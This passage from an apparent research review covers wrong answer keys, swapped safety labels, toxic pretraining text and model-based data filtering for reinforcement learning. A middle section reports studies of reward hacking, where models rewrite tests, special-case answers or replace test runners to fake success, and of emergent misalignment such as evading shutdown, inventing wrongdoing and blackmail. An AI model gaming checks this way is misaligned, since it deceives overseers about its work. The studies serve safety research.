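Zhu and Kang found that 8 of 20 supposedly wrong labels from Shao and colleagues' set were correct, so they filtered the set. They gave GPT-5 Pro each question and its original key and asked it to list every valid answer. A program compared the supposedly wrong label with this list, and GPT-5 then judged whether the two were equivalent despite differences in format. Incomplete keys accounted for 9.0% of the set. Zhu and Kang excluded these problems and those with failed comparisons, 16.4% in total, which left 12,769 problems.

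Here the filtering removed correct labels from a set that was supposed to be entirely wrong, the reverse of its usual purpose. Its errors matter because it changed a scientific conclusion. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of GPT-5's verdicts, added the errors they found to its instructions, and repeated the process on a new sample. They found no errors in the final 100. If the true error rate were $e$, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be $(1-e)^{100}$, which falls to 5% at $e \approx 0.03$. They could therefore be 95% confident that GPT-5 erred in at most about 3% of cases.

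This bound covers GPT-5's verdicts on equivalence, not GPT-5 Pro's lists of answers. As Zhu and Kang point out, a wrong answer on a list can only cause a needless removal, which makes the dataset smaller. A missing answer, however, can leave a right label in the set, and there is some reason to think this happened. If only 16.4% of the labels had been right, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right ones only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have been unusual by chance, or the filter may have missed some right labels. If it did, wrong labels would probably look less harmful than they are.

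Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes through the data. Training on wrong labels instead of right ones lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics contest. It worked no better than rewarding any boxed answer. The loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from about 1.5 points at 10% to nearly 10 points at 100%. A 1.5-point difference would mean little by itself, since the sampling error of a score on 500 problems is nearly two points, but the steady decline as the share grows makes it more credible.

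In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training with wrong labels scored only 5 points below training with right ones and 10 points above training with the reward for boxed answers. They suggested that wrong labels might help because many are close to the right value and because earning the reward requires an answer that the verifier can read. Zhu and Kang's result fits the second explanation. The right labels in the original set may have produced the rest of the gain. But Zhu and Kang did not train on the unfiltered labels for comparison, so some of the difference may come from how the two groups ran their training.

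The wrong labels in this set were also unusually harmful, because each was the model's own most frequent answer. The model earned 149% more reward on them than on right labels, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", because training rewards mistakes the model already tends to make and does little to push it toward other answers. On AIME, its average answer shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. When it had several tries at a problem, its success rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

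Random labels did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. A label that no attempt matches has no effect, so the damage probably came from attempts that matched by accident. Nearly all such attempts are wrong, and if only one in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is +3.87. Shao and colleagues' random rewards, by contrast, were as likely to go to a correct attempt as to a wrong one.

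Zhu and Kang also tested five algorithms that might reduce the damage, using training data with half of the labels wrong. One was the forward correction by Cai and colleagues, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rate. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels. This is unsurprising for the forward correction, since wrong answer keys violate its assumptions.

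### Human errors in database queries

Wrong labels made from a model's mistakes may not resemble the errors people make, so Zhu and Kang also used BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with the database queries that answer them. They drew 600 training samples at random. One researcher corrected each sample, another checked the correction, and a third settled disagreements. They found errors in 372 of the 600 samples, or 62%.

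They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, for ten passes through either the original or the corrected samples. The test set also contained errors, so they used a version that others had corrected and that they checked themselves. Models trained on the original samples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction didn't help consistently here either.

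This is the stronger evidence for developers, because the errors were real, the models were larger and came from several families, and the questions were essentially the same in both conditions. But it measures the benefit of repairing faulty samples rather than filtering them out. A perfect filter would have removed the 372 faulty samples and left only 228 for training. The experiment doesn't show whether training on those 228 would have worked as well as training on the corrected set of 600, or even better than training on the original 600.

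Errors can also be rarer or milder than in BIRD. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based mathematics verifier rejected some correct answers, and correcting those rejections raised accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%.

### Small losses on coding problems

Plesner and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with Qwen3 8B and MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. They trained on 374 problems and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 others, with a small penalty for answers without a code block. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to invert the results of its whole group.

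With clean rewards, the model averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations. At every noise rate tested up to 20%, the average stayed within one percentage point of this, and at 30% it was 2.0 points lower. These averages are uncertain because they come from three to six runs per noise rate. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and at 5% noise it extends to a loss of 4.3. The intervals don't include the uncertainty from testing on only 90 problems. At 40% noise, the average peak score was 0.817, compared with 0.900 with clean rewards.

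Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the verifier kept rising. Both verifiers recognised over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one was less often right when it approved a result. Each figure comes from a single run, and the verifiers differ in more than their error rates. Still, the weak verifier reduced accuracy far more than 20% random noise did, which is consistent with the model learning to exploit the verifier's systematic errors.

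### Why the losses differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once. "Passes" in the table means how often training went through the whole set of problems.

| Experiment | Errors in the rewards | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, mathematics | 40% of problems inverted at random | Less than 1 | 3.8 points |
| Plesner and colleagues, coding | 20% of groups inverted, redrawn each time | About 33 | Less than 1 point |
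| Plesner and colleagues, coding | Weak model as verifier | Not fixed to problems | 19.6 points |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | 10% of labels wrong | 3 | About 1.5 points |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | All labels wrong | 3 | 8.5 to 10 points |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | 62% of samples with human errors | 10 | 5.7 to 12.1 points |

The experiments differ in whether the same error recurs. In Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, each problem came up about 33 times, and at 20% noise its rewards were inverted in only about 7 of those. They say they did not test persistent errors. Lv and colleagues' errors had little chance to recur, because the 150 steps they report used fewer than 20,000 of their 57,000 problems. A wrong answer key causes the same error in every pass over the data, so Zhu and Kang's experiments are a better guide to mislabelled training data.

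Inverting the rewards on a problem gives every wrong answer the same reward, and these answers may have little in common, whereas a wrong label taken from the model's own mistakes rewards one answer that the model already favours.

Persistence can't explain everything, though. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also used fixed wrong labels that matched the model's most common mistake, but found little loss when up to 30% of labels were wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science. Llama in mathematics and Qwen on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data, did clearly worse once half the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward was almost the same at every noise level, which suggests that it memorised both the correct and the incorrect labels.

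Rahman and colleagues attribute this to pretraining: a model that already reasons well in a subject can improve for longer before it starts to memorise. To test this, they gave a Llama model further pretraining on mathematics and then trained it on worked-out reasoning. The retrained model improved under noisy rewards, where the original had failed. So the accuracy lost to wrong labels depends partly on the model, and a test on Qwen in mathematics will probably underestimate the loss for other models and subjects.

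The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which score is used. Plesner and colleagues' main score gives partial credit to a program that passes two of its three tests. At 40% noise, the share of programs that passed all three fell from 0.814 to 0.756, but the chance that at least one of 16 programs passed was unchanged at 0.894. Lv and colleagues report the best score reached during training, which can hide a later decline.

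Zhu and Kang's estimate of a 1.5-point loss is probably the most relevant for a mathematics dataset with 10% wrong labels, although the loss could be considerably different for another model or subject. With error rates like BIRD's, a developer should expect to lose much more.

### Repairing labels during training

Yang and colleagues tried to repair wrong labels during training without a stronger model. They noticed that, early in training, a model gets better even at the mislabelled problems, because what it learns from the others carries over. Their method, Online Label Refinement, uses this improvement to replace labels:

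1. For the first few passes, the model trains on the labels as they are. The method records its most frequent answer to each problem and the share of attempts that give it.
2. It then replaces a label with the current most frequent answer if that share has been rising and the answer is also the one that came out on top most often in earlier passes.
3. If either condition fails, the original label stays.

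Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 mathematics problems. Their inactive labels were text the model was unlikely to produce, and their active labels were wrong answers it gave during training. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 24.8%.

| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, with repair | Active | Active, with repair |
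|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

At every share, active labels reduced accuracy more than inactive ones, and at 90% they left the model less accurate than before training. Repair improved accuracy in every row, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. With active labels, the repaired run at 50% beat the one at 30%, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Repair also helped with 4,000 problems, half of them mislabelled, adding 3.6 points with active labels and 5.6 with inactive ones.

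Online Label Refinement's success is consistent with Zhu and Kang's finding that correction algorithms fail, because it changes the labels and the algorithms they tested left them in place. With half the labels wrong and active, more than 90% of the answers the method selected were right.

The method works only if the model's most frequent answer becomes the right one. If a wrong label matches a mistake that the model already favours, training makes that mistake more frequent. The mistake can then meet both conditions for replacing the label, in which case the method replaces the label with the same wrong answer. At 90% active labels, repair brought the model back only to about where it had started.

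## What do toxic samples teach a model, and does removing them help?

A toxic sample can teach a model something that carries over to many problems, while a wrong answer key usually teaches it a wrong answer to just one. Some toxic samples reward harmful or dishonest behaviour, and these matter most in reinforcement learning. Others contain harmful text, which matters most in pretraining, where the model learns to predict the text itself. In reinforcement learning, a sample with a harmful request teaches refusal if the reward goes to attempts that refuse it, so a filter that removes everything with harmful wording also removes that lesson.

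### Tasks that only cheating can pass

Suppose a programming task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test wrongly requires it to reject 7. No honest solution can pass, but an attempt can still earn the reward by treating 7 as a special case, rewriting the test, or ending the program before the tests run. If one of eight attempts does this, training makes cheating more likely, but if none does, the model learns nothing from the task.

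Treating 7 as a special case helps only on this task, while ending the program early works on every task whose tests have the same weakness. Early exits can therefore come to dominate during training, much as the word "python" did in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

The damage therefore depends on how readily a model tries to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by having Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the task description. Some tasks got one wrong expected result, and others got an extra test that conflicted with an existing one. Models were instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the model had cheated. Among the tasks with one wrong expected result, GPT-5 passed 76% of those from SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software with many files.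 It passed only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects on cheating. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. On the SWE-bench version, giving GPT-5 the option to flag the task for a human cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

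Zhong and colleagues did not train any models, but their results matter for filtering. A filter that kept the tasks GPT-5 solved would have kept three quarters of the first set of impossible tasks, because GPT-5 passed their tests by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, which suggests hiding them from the filter model too. Checking that each task's original solution passes its tests is simpler and would also catch every task in the SWE-bench half of the benchmark.

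Filtering for difficulty can make cheating more likely. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, Golechha, Black and Bloom wanted their models to cheat, so they switched to harder problems and removed those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, until it solved only about 5% of the rest. Their models then cheated more consistently. A developer who removes easy problems for other reasons may get the same result, because cheating raises reward most where honest attempts rarely succeed.

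### Does the habit spread?

A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks would be a much bigger problem if the same training also made it deceptive or hostile elsewhere, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

The first evidence came from training on written examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before the training. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. In the earlier conference version, *Emergent Misalignment*, training on the same insecure code had no such effect when the request gave a harmless reason for it, such as a lesson on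 security.

Harmless cheating can have a similar effect. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of cheating at low-stakes tasks, and some of the models then gave dangerous advice or tried to evade shutdown. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on mildly harmful cheating also led to much more seriously harmful cheating. But in all these experiments, the models imitated examples that someone had chosen. Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask for tests with more realistic training.

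Anthropic ran such a test in late 2025, using coding tasks from its own reinforcement learning (MacDiarmid et al., *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). The researchers first told the model about possible cheats, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, which are machine-written articles. The model learned to cheat. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), it also became misaligned on all of Anthropic's tests, which covered sabotage, cooperation with malicious users, and pretending to share its developer's aims.

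Three later studies tried to reproduce this with open models, and their results differ.

Golechha and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on tasks with three possible cheats. It was easy to make the models cheat but harder to make them misaligned. The highest overall misalignment score was 8.6% when the prompt described the cheats and 14.8% when the models had also trained on documents about them. Most of the 14.8% came from one test, in which a trading assistant can invent a legal violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. The model that scored 14.8% did this in 71% of trials, but it scored 3% on a test of whether it would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system.

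Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on many kinds of coding tasks without using documents about cheating. Both models found ways to cheat by themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. The cheating carried over to new coding tasks and, less often, to other tasks with an obvious score. But scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test both before and after training. The result was the same even when the prompt called cheating a clear sign of a misaligned model and training rewarded it anyway.

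In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found broad misalignment in models that learned to cheat. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with wrong tests and included hints about the cheats in the prompt. After 24 training steps of four problems each, the models cheated nearly every time. Their misalignment scores, an average of ten measures on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs. Models that never learned to cheat, including those trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed, scored lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the grading.

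The disagreement may be partly due to what the models had already learned about cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents teach a model to treat the various cheats as a single trait and to associate it with a malicious character. The models in *Shallow Beliefs* became misaligned without such documents, but the hints in their prompts may have had a similar effect. The choice of model probably matters too. GPT-OSS-120B also showed little or no increase in misalignment in Golechha and colleagues' experiments, where the prompt did describe the cheats. Yet both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became misaligned when trained on examples of insecure code.

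So models trained on tasks that reward cheating reliably learn to cheat, and sometimes learn worse behavior. The cheating alone is reason enough to repair or remove such tasks. It is harder to judge how many of them a developer can safely miss, because these studies used tasks built to be exploitable, while an ordinary training set may contain only a few exploitable tasks.

Developers have also started to test for the habit directly. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic expanded its pre-release checks to include a security exercise that has no legitimate solution.

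### Swapped safety labels

Some reinforcement learning uses a reward model trained on preference data. Each sample is a pair of outputs with a label for the better one, or for safety data, the safer one. The usual formula turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ is labelled safer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels as probable as possible. A swapped label therefore raises the score of the harmful output and lowers that of the safe one.

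Suppose that one output in each pair is clearly safer, but a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are swapped. If the reward model can't memorise individual pairs, it does best by predicting the safer output with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. The difference in scores then settles at

$$r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{harmful}} = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This is 4.6 with 1% of labels swapped, 2.9 with 5%, and 2.2 with 10%. At 5%, each swapped label influences the scores 19 times as much as a correct one, because it contradicts what the reward model has already learned.

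The safe output still scores higher, so if the reward measured only safety, random swaps would do little harm until they approached half the labels. But developers usually also want helpful outputs. Suppose the final reward adds a safety score to a helpfulness score, and a harmful output scores 2.5 higher on helpfulness. With 5% of the safety labels swapped, the safe output's total reward is still higher by 0.4. With 10% swapped, the harmful output's total is higher by 0.3, and reinforcement learning makes that output more probable.

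Systematic label swaps are worse than random ones. If annotators consistently misread one type of request, the reward model learns to score harmful outputs higher for that type, and does the same on new requests. A stronger model can look for swaps by relabelling each pair, but a disagreement doesn't prove that the original label is wrong, because the annotators and the stronger model may have different standards of safety. Dropping every disputed pair leaves a dataset that reflects the stronger model's standard.

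### Filtering dangerous knowledge

For harmful text, most of the evidence comes from pretraining. In an Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the above-chance accuracy, (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25). Scores on general knowledge, science, prose and code did not drop significantly.

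The stronger filter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse, although it had been the best of several classifiers on labelled test documents, slightly ahead of a much smaller model trained for the task. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so Chen and colleagues used it as a second step after the small model. The resulting language model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that the test documents differed too much from real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written those documents, which may have made them easier for it to classify.

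In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect. They used Llama 3.3 70B to compile a list of terms from papers on biological threats, then removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, 8.4% of the pretraining text. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the rest scored close to chance on the harder version of their biothreat knowledge test, in which it could not compare the answer options. Its general abilities did not measurably decline. The model still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred steps.

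That resistance matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. It does not stop a model from using information it finds elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well.

Later reports from developers were less encouraging. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse explained in 2026 why the company had not adopted filtering as its main protection against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about weapons had a small effect, while removing enough to make a real difference would probably have removed much of the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry. Models that can search for information also depend less on knowledge learned in training. O'Brien has pointed out that negative results from OpenAI are also hard to reconcile with the positive ones.

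The breadth of the filters may explain some of this. Anthropic's published filter was precise and removed a third of a small amount of knowledge. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was deliberately broad, and the models were small enough that they knew little advanced biology to begin with. A larger model could also work out some of the missing facts from related ones, though neither study tested this.

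A broad filter discards a lot of harmless text. For the final stage of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues tried a second step, in which a small classifier reviewed every document that the word list had flagged. The share of documents removed fell from 9.4% to 5.0%, so the classifier judged nearly half of the flagged documents harmless. They also mention that cultural bias is a known problem in content moderation. For example, a filter that flags the name of a minority group can remove the group's own writing along with abuse directed at it.

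### When toxic text helps

A model can be insulting without any special knowledge, but to explain how to make a pathogen it needs particular facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering can remove dangerous knowledge but is much less reliable against toxic behaviour. They cite other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

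Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, go further and argue for adding toxic text. They trained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text mixed with different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. They then tried to make each model less toxic. One method, steering, shifts the model's activations, as it writes, away from a direction that represents toxicity. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

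| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Toxic text made the untreated model worse but the treated models better. Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so their directions overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

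$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare pattern became less entangled as it appeared more often. If toxicity has its own direction, steering can suppress it without disturbing much else.

Steering became less effective, however, above 10% toxic text. Strong steering also made models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger in the model trained with toxic data. Because the toxic posts were added to a fixed amount of clean text, the models trained on them also had more training text overall. The largest practical concern is that the benefit depends on the later treatment, so anyone who can remove that treatment from a downloaded model is left with the more toxic version.

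Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. The untreated model's toxicity score doesn't measure either effect. A developer who wants a model to moderate content, or to filter other data, may need to keep some toxic text in the training data.

### Keeping the samples but changing their context

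Developers can label toxic text instead of removing it. In one method, each pretraining passage begins with a sentence that calls it toxic or non-toxic, and developers then put the non-toxic label in the finished model's prompt. This reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on one test, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another. The same classifier supplied the labels and measured the result. Chen and colleagues object that labelling still teaches the model harmful knowledge, which a user might extract with the right prompt. Labelling is therefore a poor substitute for filtering out weapons research, but a reasonable option for insults.

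Another option is to remove less data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model can still learn from the rest of a useful text that contains a dangerous passage.

Inoculation prompting is the closest equivalent to a label for tasks that reward cheating. The training prompt says that cheating is acceptable on this task, much as Betley and colleagues made insecure code harmless by presenting it as part of a lesson on security. The model should then be less likely to associate cheating with being bad. Jose and Stastny used the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", and their models were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic's original study also found that this worked, but Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit.

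Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this view in advance, so that later training would need no special prompts. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described cheating favorably, even under hostile questioning. A developer who had only asked for its opinion would have expected low misalignment after it learned to cheat, but its scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

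Even when inoculation works, the model still learns to cheat, because the reward has not changed. Closing the loophole or removing the task prevents both the cheating and whatever might spread from it.

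## How does a stronger model pick out bad samples, and does strength make it a better filter?

A common way of finding wrong labels in other kinds of machine learning works poorly for RLVR. Developers training an image classifier can keep the samples whose labels the model already predicts well, because those labels are probably right. Yang and colleagues point out that such samples have no training value in RLVR, and they call selecting clean samples in advance an unsolved problem. Developers therefore use a second model to find bad samples, either by solving each problem again or by judging whether the question makes sense. They can also compare how often a weak and a strong model earn the reward.

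### Solving each problem again

The filter model solves the question without seeing the answer key, and a program or another model compares its answer with the key. A match suggests that the key is right, because two independent sources seldom give the same wrong answer. If the answers differ, either the key or the filter could be wrong.

*Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Indian entrance exam questions from the education company PhysicsWallah. GPT-OSS-120B solved the questions, and a Qwen3 model compared its solutions with the answer key.

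1. GPT-OSS-120B tried each question once. About 80% of the answers matched the key, and those questions stayed.
2. It tried each remaining question four more times. One match was enough, which saved another 8%.
3. It tried the rest sixteen more times, which saved another 4%.

The researchers dropped what was left, which reduced the collection from 1.36 million questions to 1.25 million.

Accepting a question when any attempt matches its answer key keeps more hard questions, but also more questions with wrong keys. If the filter gives a certain answer in 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 21 attempts gives it is 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. The rule therefore usually keeps a question with that answer as its key, whether or not the key is correct. AceReason-Nemotron's stricter rule, which required the filter's most frequent answer to match the key, would usually remove the question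 in both cases. Multiple-choice questions, which are common in entrance exams, make false agreement more likely because a random guess among four options matches a wrong key a quarter of the time.

A mismatch can also help repair the answer key. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) treats a key as potentially wrong if OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 agree on a different answer, and replaces it with o4-mini's answer. This keeps a problem that would otherwise be discarded, but if both models make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the new key.

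Comparing final answers doesn't check the reasoning, which matters when the training data include written solutions. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared solutions a model wrote without knowing the answer with solutions it wrote after being shown the answer and asked to reach it. Both sets passed the same correctness filter, but training on the second set sharply lowered accuracy because its solutions argued backwards from the answer instead of deriving it. Asking the model to reach the answer did more damage than showing it the answer. Asking a filter to justify an answer key may therefore be risky, since the filter might produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

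### Checking the question itself

Some questions lack a necessary condition or contain contradictory conditions. A strong model may still guess the intended answer, so having it solve the questions again doesn't reliably expose these flaws.

Rastogi and colleagues therefore asked a Qwen3 model whether each question contained enough information to solve it. They also removed questions that contained images, had formulas that would not display, or fell outside the exam subjects. Together, these steps removed about 24% of the original 1.78 million questions, before any check of the answers. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) divides the judgement into five steps and provides 2,147 expert-checked questions. Without such a test set, a developer knows how many questions a filter removed but not how many of those were sound.

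For tasks that involve tools, the developer can check more than the final answer. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a project at Huawei Cloud, keeps a generated task only if the recorded actions, the resulting changes in the software environment and the grading criteria agree. If the task is to cancel an order, for example, the actions should include a cancellation, the database should show it, and the grading rule should reward it. Language models propose the tasks, but programs and solvers provide the evidence that they are correct, so the check depends less on a stronger model's judgment.

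### Comparing a weak model with a strong one

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used two models to build GURU, a collection of 92,000 reinforcement learning samples in six subjects. A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a strong one from the Qwen3 series, with 30 billion parameters, each attempted every sample 16 times. The researchers removed a sample if any of three conditions held:

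1. **The weak model's pass rate was at least 15/16.** The sample is too easy to teach the model much.
2. **The strong model's pass rate was 0.** The question may be ambiguous, the label may be wrong, or the task may be unsuitable, for example because it requires extreme numerical precision or an external tool.
3. **The weak model's pass rate was higher than the strong model's.** The researchers found that this often happened because the label was wrong and the weak model kept giving the same wrong answer. They suspect that it had memorised the faulty question and answer during earlier training.

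Comparing the two models' pass rates can catch wrong labels that solving the problem again would miss. Suppose the answer key wrongly lists 15, and the weak model gives 15 in twelve of its attempts and the strong model in two. A check that accepted any match would confirm the key because of the strong model's two mistakes. The comparison would catch the error because the weak model has the higher pass rate.

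The weak model can also score higher by chance. If each model has a 50% chance of solving a sound problem, the weak model will have the higher pass rate in about 43% of such tests. Requiring the weak model to lead by several attempts would keep most of these problems but let more wrong labels through.

The table gives the number of samples before and after this step. Earlier steps had already removed duplicates and samples with obvious faults.

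| Subject | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 118,200 | 54,400 | 54% |
| Code | 23,700 | 18,100 | 24% |
| Science | 31,700 | 3,600 | 89% |
| Logic | 13,600 | 6,300 | 54% |
| Simulation (predicting what code does) | 12,100 | 3,700 | 69% |
| Tables | 10,300 | 6,100 | 41% |

The rules also removed easy samples and were stricter in two subjects, so these losses are not estimates of how many labels were wrong. In science, where a small language model checks the answers, Cheng and colleagues kept a sample only if the strong model's pass rate was at least 0.5 higher than the weak model's. In mathematics, they also dropped problems that the strong model solved at least 75% of the time if its pass rate was no more than 6/16 higher than the weak model's.

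The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either the filtered or the unfiltered mathematics problems. Filtering raised the best score by 2.8 points on MATH-500, 6.3 on AMC and 5.9 on AIME 2024. But the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell by 9.2 points because accuracy collapsed partway through training. The filtered problems were harder and probably also cleaner, and the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of cleanliness.

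### The cost of removing good samples

Suppose that 10% of 10,000 samples are bad. A filter catches 80% of the bad samples and wrongly removes 10% of the good ones.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Kept | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 |

The share of bad samples falls from 10% to 2.4% (200 of 8,300). But more than half of the removed samples are good, because the original data had nine times as many good samples as bad ones. If only 1% of the samples had been bad, the same filter would have removed 80 bad ones and 990 good ones.

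Losing a random 10% of the good samples would usually matter little, but a filter that solves problems again is most likely to lose the hard ones. Suppose that 2,000 of the 9,000 good problems are hard, and that 800 of the 900 wrongly removed problems are hard. The filter then deletes 40% of the hard problems and only about 1% of the others. It removes every problem it can never solve, even if the answer key is correct. This does more harm as the trained model approaches the filter's level, because the problems that could still teach the model something are the ones the filter removed.

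*Magistral* re-graded its mathematics problems with a stronger model to reduce this loss. Its difficulty filter still cut 501,000 problems to 38,000, partly because it also removed easy ones. *AgentOmnia* keeps some hard tasks in use by starting new attempts partway through a known solution when every attempt at a task fails. The starting point moves back towards the beginning as the model improves.

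In other datasets, the hard samples are the bad ones. *ConFit v3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a model that ranks résumés for a job. Its developers tried several ways of cleaning the data, including having a language model select suitable samples. Removing every sample with an average reward below 0.4 worked best. Many of these samples contained candidates who looked stronger than the one the employer had accepted but had no positive label, probably because they had never applied. This simple difficulty rule worked better than a model's judgement, but it might do badly on mathematics problems with reliable answer keys.

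A developer can check a random subset of the removed samples to find out which case applies. In the example, checking all 1,700 removals would take about a sixth as much work as checking the whole set and could recover up to 900 good problems.

Measuring difficulty only once causes avoidable loss of training signal. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) repeated a difficulty measurement with five random seeds on 1,023 problems. The filter flagged 218 problems every time and 404 at least once. Removing the 218 would lose only 5% of the usable training signal, because the model never solved most of them and a group of equal rewards gives GRPO no signal. Removing all 404 would lose 28%.

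Even a filter that makes no mistakes can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a simple statistical model that generates its own training data. The filter accepted a generated answer only if its exact error was below a threshold. When training could change only some of the model's parameters, lowering the threshold reduced the final error at first, but lowering it further increased the error because too few samples remained. In some conditions, the filter also mostly accepted samples that the model already fitted well.

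### Is the stronger model the better filter?

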